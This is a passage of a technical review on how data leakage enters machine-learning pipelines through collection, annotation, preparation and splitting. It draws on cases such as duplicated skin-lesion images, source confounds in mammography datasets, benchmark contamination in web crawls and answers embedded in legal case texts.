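# Where data leakage enters the machine-learning pipeline: collection, annotation, preparation, splitting and deduplication

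## What data leakage is and the stages at which it can enter

Data leakage is an error in building or testing a machine-learning model. It occurs when people train a model, or choose between models, using information that nobody would have when using the model for real. The test score then overstates what the model can do, or becomes meaningless. The error is common in the sciences that have adopted machine learning. As of May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list of published reviews, covered 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

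Leakage can enter when people collect the records, attach the correct answers (annotation), clean and reshape the data (preparation), or divide it into one part for fitting the model and another for measuring its performance (splitting). A leak that starts early may do no damage until a later step.

### How a model gets its score

Most writing on leakage concerns supervised learning, where each record in the dataset pairs inputs, called features, with the answer the model should give, called the label. In a medical dataset, the features might be the pixels of a scan and the label "diseased" or "healthy". An algorithm fits a function from features to labels, and that function is the model.

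A model's score on the records used to fit it is a poor measure of how well it will do on new ones. In *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023) give the extreme example of a nearest-neighbour model with one neighbour. It stores every training record and gives each new record the label of the most similar stored one. It therefore scores perfectly on its own training records, however it would perform on new patients. To avoid this problem, practitioners fit the model to a training set and measure it on a held-back test set, which stands in for future patients.

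Researchers often set aside a third portion of the data, the validation set, for choosing hyperparameters. These are settings that fitting the model doesn't determine, such as how heavily to penalise complicated solutions. Researchers compare the candidates on the validation set and leave the test set alone until the choice is final, because the best of fifty candidates on any set of records owes its score partly to luck. Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete note in *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) that papers often use "validation set" to mean the test set.

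When data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation. In the k-fold version, they split the dataset into k equal parts, fit the model on all but one, test it on the one left out, repeat until each part has been the test set once, and average the scores. If they use the same loop to choose the model's settings and to report the score, the test parts influence the choice and the score comes out too high. Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the settings in an inner loop that uses only the training parts.

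Many published scores are AUCs (areas under the ROC curve). A classifier usually outputs a number for each case, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Accuracy can mislead when one label is rare. If 95 of 100 patients are healthy, a model that predicts "healthy" every time is 95% accurate but has an AUC of only 0.5.

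Why should a score on held-out records say anything about new cases? Because an average over the test records estimates the average over future ones, provided that:

- nothing about the test records influenced the model or the choice of model;
- the features will exist, with the same kind of content, when somebody uses the model;
- the test records come from the population the model is meant for.

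If all of this holds, the score is off only by chance, and a bigger test set shrinks the error. Otherwise, the score is also biased, and a bigger test set makes it more precise without removing the bias.

### Leakage and contamination

*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard definition of leakage as the introduction of "information about the data mining target that should not be legitimately available ...". The target is the label, and "mining" is an older term for learning. In practice, information is legitimate if it would be available when someone asks the model for a prediction. That depends on what the model is for, so Kaufman and colleagues start from an explicit statement of the modelling goal. Their remedy is a discipline for handling data that they call learn-predict separation.

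Information can leak through the features or through the training examples. Suppose a bank wants to predict which loans will default, and its table has a column for the date of the first letter from a debt collector. That column leaks the answer in every row and will be empty for every new applicant, so the bank has to delete it. Information can leak through examples even when every column is legitimate, because the training set may contain a copy of a test record, a closely related record, or an average that includes the test records. Deleting columns doesn't fix this kind of leak, so the practitioner has to split the data differently or do the steps in another order.

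Contamination is a form of leakage through examples in which the training data contains test items or close copies of them. People use the term mainly for language models, whose training text comes largely from the web, where public test questions may also appear. Plenty of leakage involves no test items in the training data.

Whether a use of data counts as leakage can depend on the task, even when the data stay the same. Apicella and colleagues imagine a library that wants to sort the books it already owns by genre. This task is "transductive", meaning that the model will never have to handle a book outside the collection, so it is fine to compute averages over the whole collection, including unlabelled books. If the model had to handle new books, as in an ordinary task, the same averages would leak information. The shelf code leaks the genre in both cases, since the codes for mystery novels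 begin with "MYS".

### Eight types of leak, by stage

The most cited taxonomy of leakage comes from Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. It sorts leaks by what has gone wrong, with eight types under three headings. The headings match fairly well with the three conditions for trusting a held-out score. The last column of the table below is an addition to their taxonomy and gives the stage where each type usually starts.

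| Heading | Type | Example | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | Scoring a model on its own training records | Splitting |
| No clean separation of training and test data | Pre-processing on both sets | Filling gaps with values estimated from all records | Preparation |
| No clean separation of training and test data | Feature selection on both sets | Keeping the columns that best predict the label across all records | Preparation |
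| No clean separation of training and test data | Duplicates | The same record in both sets | Collection |
| Illegitimate features | No subtypes | Use of blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of hypertension | Collection or annotation |
| Test set from the wrong distribution | Temporal leakage | Training on records later than the test records | Splitting |
| Test set from the wrong distribution | Non-independence | Samples from one patient in both sets | Splitting |
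| Test set from the wrong distribution | Sampling bias | Leaving out borderline cases of autism | Collection |

Some of these assignments are arguable. For example, a researcher might drop the borderline cases while cleaning the data, in which case the bias starts in preparation. Illegitimate features have no subtypes because, as Kapoor and Narayanan explain, judging whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the particular field.

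Kapoor and Narayanan describe their scheme of leakage types as covering collection, pre-processing, modelling and evaluation, but it has no separate type for annotation, so a leak that begins with the annotators has to be classed under another type. Some of these leaks fit easily. Sasse and colleagues describe radiologists who label images as diseased or healthy and also note the size and position of each abnormality. If those notes are used as features, they count as illegitimate features under the scheme. The model does very well in testing but is useless afterwards, because it was meant to work without the radiologists' manual work. The scheme fits much less well when the pattern is in the examples themselves. For instance, paid writers composing sentences for a reasoning test might tend to use the word "not" whenever the answer is "false". In that case no column is illegitimate, and there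 may be nothing wrong with the split.

Apicella and colleagues instead classify leakage by where it enters the pipeline, so their categories map more easily onto the four stages. Data-induced leakage is already in the dataset once it is built, so it covers both collection and annotation. Preprocessing-related leakage comes from normalising, cleaning, filling in missing values or selecting features without keeping training and test data separate. Split-related leakage comes from how the data is divided.

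The two schemes sometimes classify the same mistake differently, because Kapoor and Narayanan look at what it broke and Apicella and colleagues look at where it came from. One example is oversampling, in which a researcher adds copied or synthetic records to a rare class. If this happens before the split, Kapoor and Narayanan file it under pre-processing, while Apicella and colleagues call it data-induced because it changes which records exist. When someone merges overlapping datasets, Kapoor and Narayanan treat the resulting duplicates as a failure of separation, while Apicella and colleagues assign them to collection.

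### Whether shortcuts count

Researchers agree that a test record copied into the training set is leakage, but they disagree about whether the term covers separate, legitimate records that contain a clue to the label. The clue may be a source confound, which is a trace of where or how someone collected the record that happens to predict the label, or an annotation artifact, which is a pattern left by whoever wrote the labels or examples. A model that relies on either has learned a shortcut. Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia models that were trained on images from one hospital and failed to generalize to another because the hospitals produce images in subtly different ways. They classify this as sampling bias, which they count as a form of leakage.

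One can object that nothing has leaked, because the clue is in the image at prediction time just as it was in training, and no information has crossed from the test set to the training set. On this view, the dataset is biased and the model has learned the wrong thing, which the terms "dataset bias" and "shortcut learning" already describe. Sasse and colleagues concede that one could see such cases as "learning incorrect information rather than leakage". Apicella and colleagues make a related complaint that the earlier taxonomies confuse leakage with biased evaluation. They argue that an unrepresentative test set gives a misleading score without passing any information to the model. They say the same about repeatedly using one test set to choose between models, which they regard as a problem of multiple comparisons.

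Even Kapoor and Narayanan treat leakage more narrowly elsewhere. In the same month, they and 17 other researchers presented *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning. The three items in its leakage module cover keeping test data out of preparation and modelling, dealing with duplicates and dependencies, and justifying the features. A separate module on data quality covers whether the data represent the population of interest and how the annotators worked.

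Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, count sampling bias as leakage. They acknowledge that earlier work did not, but include it because it has the same cause as the other types (a spurious correlation between features and outcome) and the same effect (a score that is too high). Sasse and colleagues include shortcuts because of the effect alone. Apicella and colleagues also count spurious features as leakage, despite their complaints about evaluation bias. They compare such features to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

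The objection seems right that a scanner's mark will still be on future images, but the mark's link to the disease seems to matter more. That link will be gone if it existed only because the sick patients in the dataset happened to come from one site. The model could then use it in training and testing but not in deployment. This is close enough to Kaufman's idea of illegitimate information that this report uses "leakage" in the wider sense, which includes source confounds and annotation artifacts. The narrow sense would exclude almost every problem that enters during annotation, although a score that depends on an artifact is as misleading as one that depends on copied data. Repeated use of a test set also counts as leakage here, following Sasse and colleagues, who treat any data that researchers use to make a decision as training data.

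The wider sense of leakage needs a limit, or it would cover every model that performs worse than expected. A shortcut counts as leakage only if its link to the label came from how the dataset was made and would be missing where the model is meant to work. Whether a clue is a shortcut also depends on the task. In an example from Apicella and colleagues, the background of a photograph is a spurious clue for naming the object in front of it, but good evidence for telling day from night. Kapoor and Narayanan also distinguish leakage from a failure to generalise. If a team tests a model on adults and claims only that it works on adults, its failure on children is a limitation rather than leakage, because the reported score was accurate for adults.

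### One dataset through the four stages

An invented example fixes the vocabulary. A hospital group wants a model that spots broken wrists on X-rays.

It collects 1,200 image files from the archives of its two hospitals. Some patients moved from one hospital to the other and their images went with them, so 60 images appear twice in the merged dataset, as exact copies under different patient numbers.

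During annotation, radiologists mark each image as "broken" or "intact". The form also has a box for the length of the break, which they fill in whenever there is one. This length is then used as a feature, which causes label leakage because a model can get every case right by checking whether the value is missing.

In preparation, a program computes 5,000 measurements from each image, and an analyst keeps the 50 that correlate most strongly with the label across all 1,200 files. With so many candidates, some will correlate with the label by chance. Because those files include the future test images, the analyst has favoured measurements whose chance correlation also holds in the test set.

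Finally, the team randomly assigns 80% of the files to the training set and the other 20% to the test set. Many patients had a second X-ray a few weeks after the first, and some of those pairs are split between the two sets. This is group leakage, and it means a model can do well on a test image partly by matching it to the same wrist in the training set.

These leaks come to light after the stage where they began. The team will notice the break-length leak on the first day of real use, when that column is blank for everyone. The leak from the analyst's selection shows up only if somebody repeats the selection using just the training images and sees the score fall.

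The copies cause no leakage until the dataset is split. Each pair has a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 of being divided between the training and test sets, so about 19 of the 60 pairs will be. About 38 pairs will be wholly in the training set and two or three wholly in the test set. These undivided pairs give some images double weight, but they don't leak test answers into training. The 19 divided pairs do, and they affect 8% of the 240 test images. If the model would have got three quarters of those images right without leakage, but gets them all right because it memorized their copies, its test accuracy rises by 0.08 × 0.25, or two percentage points.

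If the team had kept both copies in every pair on the same side of the split, this inflation would have been zero, even with all 120 files still in the dataset. The leak starts at collection and takes effect at the split, and the team could repair it at either point. They could delete the extra copies before the split, which is called deduplication (decontamination, by contrast, deletes whatever matches a known test). They could also use a split that keeps copies together, but splitting by patient number would not do this, because the two archives number their patients differently. Changing the split would not help with the break-length column, because that column contains the answer in every row on both sides.

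## Collection: repeated records, merged sources and traces of origin

Researchers usually assemble a dataset from hospital archives, online atlases or web crawls that other people made for other purposes. The dataset can contain the same object twice or carry traces of each record's origin, and the people who later fit models to it may have no way to detect either problem.

### The same object, collected twice

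HAM10000 is a public collection of 10,015 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions from clinics in Australia and Austria. It covers only 7,470 lesions, because about a quarter of them have two or more images, from different angles or at different magnifications. The dataset includes lesion IDs, so anyone who splits it can easily keep each lesion's images together.

The makers of DermaMNIST, a popular version with images of 28 × 28 pixels, split the collection without regard to those IDs. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) found in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* that 1,006 lesions had images in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. DermaMNIST stores images as pixel arrays without file names, so they had to get the names from its makers to confirm the overlap. Their corrected version, DermaMNIST-C, moves images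 into the training set until no lesion appears in more than one set. This shrank the test set from 2,005 images to 1,227.

A few of the lesion IDs were wrong. Abhishek and colleagues converted each image in HAM10000 into a list of numbers, compared the lists, and looked through the 1,000 most similar pairs of images. In 18 pairs, the two images showed the same lesion but had different lesion IDs, and seven of those pairs had images in different partitions of DermaMNIST. All 18 were among the 500 most similar pairs, so probably few such errors remain undetected.

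Fitzpatrick17k had a worse problem with duplicates. Its 16,577 photographs of skin conditions come from two online atlases and have no IDs to show which pictures belong together. The same program found 1,425 pairs with a similarity above 0.95, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,402 of them as duplicates. Abhishek and colleagues then searched more widely and found 2,297 clusters of copies, some with as many as ten images. Comparing the files byte by byte, the simplest test for copies, would have found none of them because the copies differed in cropping, lighting or resolution, or were mirror images.

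In 93 of the 1,425 pairs, the two images had different diagnoses. Duplicates like these can lower a test score, because a model that has memorised the training copy will get the test copy wrong. The corrected version, Fitzpatrick17k-C, drops every cluster whose labels conflict and keeps one image from each remaining cluster. It also removes images that don't show skin, such as photographs of plants and animals. It has 11,394 images and a proper test set, which the original benchmark lacked.

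Scores moved in both directions after the leak was removed. ResNet-18, a standard image network, classified 73.5% of test images correctly on DermaMNIST and 82.5% on DermaMNIST-C. On Fitzpatrick17k, accuracy on images that a dermatologist had verified fell from 26.7% to 4.65%, while accuracy on a random test set rose from 20.2% to 24.05%. Abhishek and colleagues warn against comparing the old and new figures, because the corrections also changed the size of the training set and the contents of the test set. They still attribute the high original scores on Fitzpatrick17k to the duplicates and the missing test set. That is plausible for the verified images, but it can't explain the rise on the random test set. The experiments show that the leak existed but don't measure how much it inflated the scores.

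Merging datasets can also create overlap between training and test data, even when each dataset's own split has none. CBIS-DDSM, a public set of digitised mammograms, has one part for calcifications (small calcium deposits) and another for masses. Each part has an official train-test split with no patient on both sides. But Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) report in *Label leakage through file headers* that 31 patients are in the training set of one part and the test set of the other. Pooling the parts while keeping the official splits therefore puts these patients in both the training and test data.

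### When the origin of a record predicts its label

A merged dataset can leak even if no patient appears in it twice, because traces of origin may predict the diagnosis. Toufah and colleagues looked for such source confounds in six public mammography datasets. They trained a simple classifier on information that should have nothing to do with cancer, and measured how well it predicted the label. They call these tests controls:

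- The geometry control sees only the image's width, height, number of megapixels and aspect ratio. It reads them from the file header without opening the picture.
- The texture control sees four overall statistics, such as sharpness and contrast, after resizing all images to the same dimensions.
- The batch control sees only which sub-collection a record belongs to.
- The identifier-order control sees only the serial number in the patient ID.

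A control should have an AUC of about 0.50. If one exceeded 0.60, the rule was to stop and investigate the dataset before training anything on it. This threshold is a rule of thumb with no stated error rate, but it lies well outside chance variation, since the standard deviation over 20 random splits was at most 0.022 for controls that scored near 0.50.

| Dataset | Geometry | Texture | Batch | Identifier order |
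|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, local copy | 1.0000 | 0.8625 | not run | not run |
| KAU-BCMD, public archive | 0.979 | 0.847 | not run | not run |
| CMMD, both parts | 0.5000 | 0.6275 | 0.7753 | not run |
| CMMD, first part only | 0.5000 | 0.5810 | not applicable | 0.9926 |
| CBIS-DDSM, parts pooled | 0.654 | not run | not run | 0.540 |
| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of images | 0.573 | not run | not run | not run |
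| INbreast | 0.486 | not run | not run | not run |
| M-SYNTH (simulated) | not run | 0.507 | not run | not run |

The clearest failure is KAU-BCMD, a Saudi dataset whose label is the radiologist's rating of how suspicious the mammogram looks. In the local copy, the 1,865 images rated negative come in three sizes, and none of the 126 suspicious images has any of those sizes. A classifier given the image dimensions therefore makes no mistakes. The public archive has the same flaw, but the classifier's mean AUC is slightly lower there because of one patient, whose four suspicious images are 1,282 pixels wide. The other suspicious images are 1,267 pixels wide and some negative ones are 1,284, so when this patient is in the test set, the classifier ranks the four images with the negatives.

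Most image networks resize their inputs, which makes the dimensions equal but doesn't remove the problem, because texture alone still predicts the label at 0.8625 in the local copy and 0.847 in the public one. Toufah and colleagues suspect that someone exported or cropped the two classes by different procedures, though they didn't observe how anyone made the files. Such procedures could have left differences in compression and sharpening that resizing can't remove.

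The images in CMMD, a Chinese dataset, all have the same dimensions, so its geometry control scores exactly 0.5000. Its patient IDs begin with D1 or D2, depending on the sub-collection. In D1, 563 of 1,107 breasts have cancer, compared with 753 of 765 in D2. A randomly chosen malignant case therefore comes from D2 with probability 753/1,316, or 0.572, and a benign one with probability 12/556, or 0.022. Ranking cases by prefix alone, with D2 above D1 and ties counting half, gives an AUC of 0.5 + (0.572 − 0.022)/2 = 0.775.

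Although the makers of CMMD had openly described its two parts, Toufah and colleagues noticed the confound only after the texture control failed. They then restricted the dataset to D1, which passed both the geometry and texture controls, and adopted it as their clean version. Later they tried the serial number, and it predicted cancer at 0.9926. The records were in long runs of one diagnosis. When they divided the serial numbers into ten equal groups, three consecutive groups had no cancers, and nearly every case in the last two was malignant.

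A network whose only input is pixels has no access to the serial number. Record order could help it only if the order correlated with something visible in the images, such as a change of machine over the years, and nobody has tested that. The D1 result therefore shows a proven risk for any analysis that uses IDs or record order, but only a possible risk for image models.

INbreast, M-SYNTH and the available part of VinDr-Mammo passed every check that Toufah and colleagues ran on them, but the checks were limited. The team tested only geometry for INbreast and VinDr-Mammo. For M-SYNTH, they used a larger set of texture measurements and checked the metadata. CMMD's first part also passed two controls before failing a third.

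Toufah and colleagues settled parts of their procedure after seeing results. They added the batch control after finding the CMMD confound, and the identifier-order control after D1 had passed. They tested the local KAU-BCMD copy ad hoc, before writing their protocol. They also decided afterwards to judge the later datasets by the mean over 20 splits. That choice changes the result for each part of CBIS-DDSM, which fails on the mean but passes on its official split, with 0.5625 for calcifications (on only 37 test images) and 0.5884 for masses. The pooled dataset fails either way. CBIS-DDSM images are scans of film cropped to the breast, so their size may partly reflect breast size, and the verdict on the dataset is therefore weak. The findings on KAU-BCMD and the CMMD prefix are much firmer, because they hold at any threshold between 0.55 and 0.75 and anyone with the files can repeat the counts.

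All three researchers work for Qanary, which develops mammography software, and two have applied for a patent on checking inputs in this way. These interests are a reason for some caution about their advice to run such checks, but they hardly affect the counts.

They did not measure how much a real cancer model gains from these clues, but they cite an earlier study of hip fractures in which a network identified the scanner model from the X-ray with an AUC of 1.00. When that study's researchers balanced the test set so that patient and hospital factors were no longer correlated with fractures, fracture prediction fell to chance.

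### Identifiers and values recorded after the outcome

Patient IDs caused a well-known leak long before the CMMD case. Entrants in KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining competition, had to find cancers in mammograms from Siemens. The training data covered 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer, and described each suspicious spot with 117 unexplained numerical features. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008) won both tasks with the help of the ID numbers, as they describe in *Breast Cancer Identification*.

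The patient IDs fell into separate ranges. Below 20,000, 36% of 254 patients had cancer, compared with 1% of 414 patients between 100,000 and 500,000. Of the 21 patients with IDs between four million and 4,870,000, 18 had cancer, while all 1,023 patients with higher IDs were healthy. The organisers later explained that they had combined examples from different periods to get more cancer cases.

The leak's effect depended on the task. For ranking suspicious spots, adding the ID range raised the winners' score in their own tests from 0.0834 to 0.0882, on a measure that rewards finding cancer patients with few false alarms. The other task was to list as many healthy patients as possible, and including a single cancer patient disqualified the list. Adding the IDs increased the number of training patients the models could list before the first mistake from about 200 to about 1,100.

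Deleting the ID column would not have removed the leak. Perlich and colleagues trained a model to predict the ID range from the 117 image features alone, using only non-cancerous spots so that signs of cancer could not reveal the range. The AUC was 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for the highest. The images evidently carried traces of their source, perhaps because machines were calibrated differently. Any model trained on them could infer the source to some extent, and from that the chance of cancer. Perlich and colleagues concluded that every entrant's score was probably too high, including those of entrants who had never looked at the IDs.

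In another contest, deleting a leak created a new one. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, asked entrants in 2008 to identify patients who had caught pneumonia in hospital. The answer was a diagnosis code that could appear in three of the four tables, so the organisers removed it from all of them. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, noticed that a missing code, combined with another field, identified many of the positive cases. They estimate that this trace alone gave an AUC of 0.84, while the runner-up's full model scored 0.83. Their winning entry scored 0.88 with or without an explicit column for the trace. They think their feature-building software had captured the trace in some other way.

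Rosset and colleagues point out that protecting privacy can introduce this kind of clue. If a hospital replaces social security numbers with numbers that a computer system generates in sequence, each new number indicates roughly when and where someone entered the patient's record.

Hospital records also contain many values that appear only once the outcome is known or nearly certain. Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health*, imagine a model that predicts death from everything in a patient's record up to the time of death. It could learn that death follows when the ventilator has been switched off within the past hour, often after a family decides to end treatment. The model would then score very well but be of no use to a doctor.

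The way researchers choose each patient's time window can have the same effect. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, describe a common design for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For patients who develop sepsis, the data run from admission to onset. For the others, the data run to the end of the stay. Events that typically come shortly before discharge, such as weaning a patient off a ventilator, then appear mostly in the records of patients without sepsis. Even a seemingly harmless feature, the number of hours since admission, helps reveal the label. The model can't use this difference on a current patient, because nobody knows yet how the stay will end.

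Treatment records can leak the diagnosis too, for instance when they show that a doctor has already started antibiotics for sepsis. Lasko and colleagues also discuss a less obvious case, in which a fever appears before the formal diagnosis but when the condition is already plain to the staff. The fever is an early sign that the model could use in practice, but the score overstates the value of predicting sepsis at that point. Researchers therefore have to choose the moment when a prediction would be useful and remove everything recorded after it. This requires accurate times, and Rosset and colleagues complain that the INFORMS data had no precise time stamps.

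### Published test sets in web crawls

Web crawls are too large to read, so researchers use programs to search them for test items. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published an early measurement of this contamination in *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus*. They searched C4, a filtered version of a 2019 snapshot from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, for exact copies of test items, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. The first version of their paper covered five datasets. The highest rate was 14.4%, or 153 of the 1,063 test sentences in CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical.

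Later work repeated that figure. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), for example, cites it as "up to 14.4%". It is out of date even for C4, because the final version of the study covered more datasets and found matches for between 1.8% and 53.6% of test inputs. For tasks where the model has to write text, such as a summary, between 1.87% and 24.88% of the correct answers were in the crawl.

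Finding a question on the web is less serious than finding it with its answer. The CoLA sentences appeared without labels, but Dodge and colleagues noticed that most of the sentences they found were grammatical, as one would expect of published writing. A model could therefore gain a little by labelling familiar sentences as grammatical. Leaked summaries are a more direct danger, because a model that has memorised the reference summary can reproduce it without summarising anything.

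*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) searched much larger collections for items from 24 benchmarks. It split each item into overlapping 50-character strings and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings occurred somewhere in the collection. The table gives the percentage of items from some well-known benchmarks that were dirty in the Pile and DCLM-baseline, two collections for training language models, and in a raw crawl.

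| Benchmark | The Pile (text up to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The MMLU and ARC figures are more worrying than the 40.1% for SQuAD because they concern the questions themselves. For reading tests such as SQuAD, Xu and colleagues searched only for the passages, which come from Wikipedia. Across all benchmarks, 82.6% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer in the same format as the test. The figures for AIME 2024 are zero in the older collections only because the exam did not exist yet. By January 2025, three of its 30 problems were in the crawl.

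Test items reach the web by several routes. Dodge and colleagues describe tests whose makers took the material from web pages, and finished tests that someone uploaded, for example to the code-sharing site GitHub. Xu and colleagues also found items in online quizzes and other benchmarks that had borrowed them, and in blog posts and papers that quoted them as examples. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, adds synthetic training data generated from benchmark problems to these routes.

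Reports on individual models often describe contamination as rare, but a small number of documents can contain many test items. *FLUX* (2026) describes a scan of about 62 million documents that found benchmark text in only 243, or four in a million. Those 243 documents contained 517 test items, 322 of them from MMLU. If these are all different questions, they make up about 2% of MMLU's roughly 14,000. The effect on the score depends on the share of the test that has leaked, and one web page with a long list of exam questions can contain many of the leaked questions. The 2% is still far below the 27.7% in the table, probably largely because DCLM-baseline is a much bigger collection.

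### Why the modelling code looks correct

Reviewers can miss leakage from data collection even if they read every line of the code. A program that trains on DermaMNIST may load the training set, fit a network, load the test set and compute the score in the right order, but a reviewer cannot tell from the program that two of the images are of the same lesion. Similarly, a reviewer cannot tell from code that reads a folder of mammograms who exported them. Nor can a reviewer tell from a column called "hours since admission" that the clock stopped at different events for sick and healthy patients.

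This limits what automatic code checks can find. Apicella and colleagues discuss a scan that detected leakage in about 30% of 100,000 publicly available source files. They object that the scan analysed the code without information about the task, so it may have flagged legitimate work. For leaks that arise during collection, missed leaks matter more than false alarms, because such a scan would pass correct code that runs on a flawed dataset.

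Better records of provenance would have exposed most of the cases above. For medical data, this means recording which patient and lesion each file shows, its hospital, machine and export method, and when each value entered the record. For web text, it means keeping the address and date of every page. These details tend to get lost when people repackage a dataset. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of brain-tumour scans, examined two copies on the data-sharing site Kaggle that lack patient IDs. It recovered the IDs for many of the scans by matching the images to the original release, which still had them. Such identifiers belong in the dataset, where people can use them to split and check it, but not among the model's inputs.

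When the records are gone, control classifiers can find some of the traces with little effort. Toufah and colleagues read the headers of 10,229 CBIS-DDSM files in about four minutes. Perlich and colleagues devised a test that predicts the source from the features of healthy cases only. It takes little more effort than reading headers and applies to any merged dataset whose sources are known.

Someone who knows the field still has to interpret a high score on a control. In CMMD, age alone predicts cancer with an AUC of 0.68, but cancer is in fact more common in older patients, so Toufah and colleagues report the figure without treating it as a failure. Controls also detect only the clues that someone thought to test, and they don't detect repeated objects, which can be found only by comparing records with each other. For web text, the equivalent is to search the training data for known test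 items. *K2-Horizon* describes such a search and acknowledges that it misses paraphrased or translated items.

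## Annotation: labels that can be guessed without doing the task

Annotation can leak the answer even when every record is unique and comes from the same source. Every label comes from a procedure, such as a doctor applying a diagnostic threshold, a program copying section numbers out of a judgment, or a paid writer making up a wrong answer. If the inputs contain traces of that procedure, a model can learn to predict the label from those traces instead of doing the task. A random split doesn't expose the problem, because the training and test records contain the same traces.

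### Labels computed from the inputs

Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease largely from blood creatinine, urine albumin and eGFR, an estimate of the kidneys' filtration rate that laboratories usually calculate from creatinine. If a dataset's labels come from these measurements and its features include them too, a model only has to learn the diagnostic thresholds. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) reviewed 19 studies that aimed to detect the disease early, 13 of which used creatinine as a feature.

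Creatinine is an odd case of leakage because a clinic may well have the value when it asks for a prediction. But then the doctor can apply the diagnostic rule directly and has little use for a model. If the model is meant for screening people who haven't had a blood test, the value won't exist. In both cases, a high score doesn't show that the model can detect the disease early.

Hossain and colleagues sort such features into three categories. Direct leakage is the use of a measurement that defines the disease. Proxy leakage is the use of something nearly equivalent, such as blood urea nitrogen, which also rises when the kidneys fail. Temporal leakage is the use of anything recorded after the diagnosis, such as dialysis. Each study gets a score:

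L = 2 × DL + PL + 2 × TL

DL is 1 if the study has direct leakage, TL is 1 if it has temporal leakage, and each is 0 otherwise. PL is 2 if a feature's correlation with a diagnostic measurement is at least 0.85, 1 if it is between 0.6 and 0.85, and 0 if it is lower. The reviewers also gave a PL of 2 to studies with several moderately correlated features that together reflect kidney function, so PL involves judgement. A total of 3 or more counts as high leakage.

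The 14 high-leakage studies reported a mean accuracy of 95.48%, against 80.16% for the five low-leakage ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 24 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues attribute the gap to leakage, but the two groups also used different data. Eight of the high-leakage studies and none of the low-leakage ones relied on one public dataset of 400 patients from India. If that dataset is easier than the others, part of the gap is due to the choice of data and not to leaked features.

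The groups aren't cleanly separated either. One of the "low" studies used the urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio, a diagnostic marker, but direct leakage alone scores only 2. No study scored for temporal leakage, but most of the datasets lacked the time stamps needed to detect it.

An experiment in the same review gives a better idea of the effect because it compares models with and without the leaked features. Four models reached accuracies of 92.5% to 97.5% on clean features, 97.5% with proxies added, and 98.75% to 100% with the diagnostic measurements. The total gain was between 1.25 and 7.5 points, far less than 15. All the accuracies are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a test set of about 80 patients, so the smallest gain may come from a single patient. The leak could add little because the clean models were already so accurate, but it could add much more on a harder dataset.

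### Answers written in the text

Sometimes the label appears in the input word for word. In statute prediction, a model reads the facts of a legal case and predicts which laws apply. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) found the labels inside the case descriptions of two widely used datasets, ILSI and ECtHR_B. ILSI has more than 66,000 Indian cases, with 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code as possible labels. ECtHR_B has 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with ten articles of the European Convention as possible labels.

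In one ILSI case, the correct labels are Sections 452, 302 and 34, and the description mentions an arrest for offences under "Sections 302/34 and 452". Both datasets were built automatically from court documents, which discuss the relevant law along with the facts. A model can read the labels from such mentions without any training on the dataset.

Pawar and colleagues argue that a real case description, written before a court has discussed the case, would never contain this information. That seems too strong, because in another of their examples the section numbers come from the police, who registered the offences when they took the complaint. A defence lawyer's assistant could legitimately use those numbers, but a tool that helps a victim decide what to report could not.

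To fix this, they masked every number in the text with a fixed character. They considered masking only the section numbers, but courts write these in so many ways that a program would miss some. Masking every number also removes dates and sums of money, which they think seldom matter for this task. But it removes ages too, and a victim's age matters for some offences.

Even this blunt method leaves clues to the answer in the text. One of the European examples quotes a court on "the prohibition of discrimination pursuant to Article 14". Masking removes the 14, but the remaining words still identify the article, because its title is "Prohibition of discrimination".

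This work doesn't show how much the leak inflates scores. Pawar and colleagues found the leak by reading a random selection of cases, and they don't report how common it is or how their models would score without masking. Their masked model scored slightly lower than the best published ones on macro-averaged F1, which balances missed labels against false ones and gives each law equal weight. It scored 0.355 against 0.389 on ILSI, and 0.763 against 0.781 on ECtHR_B. The other models may have used the section numbers, but they also differ in design, so the gap doesn't measure the leak's effect.

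### Habits that many writers share

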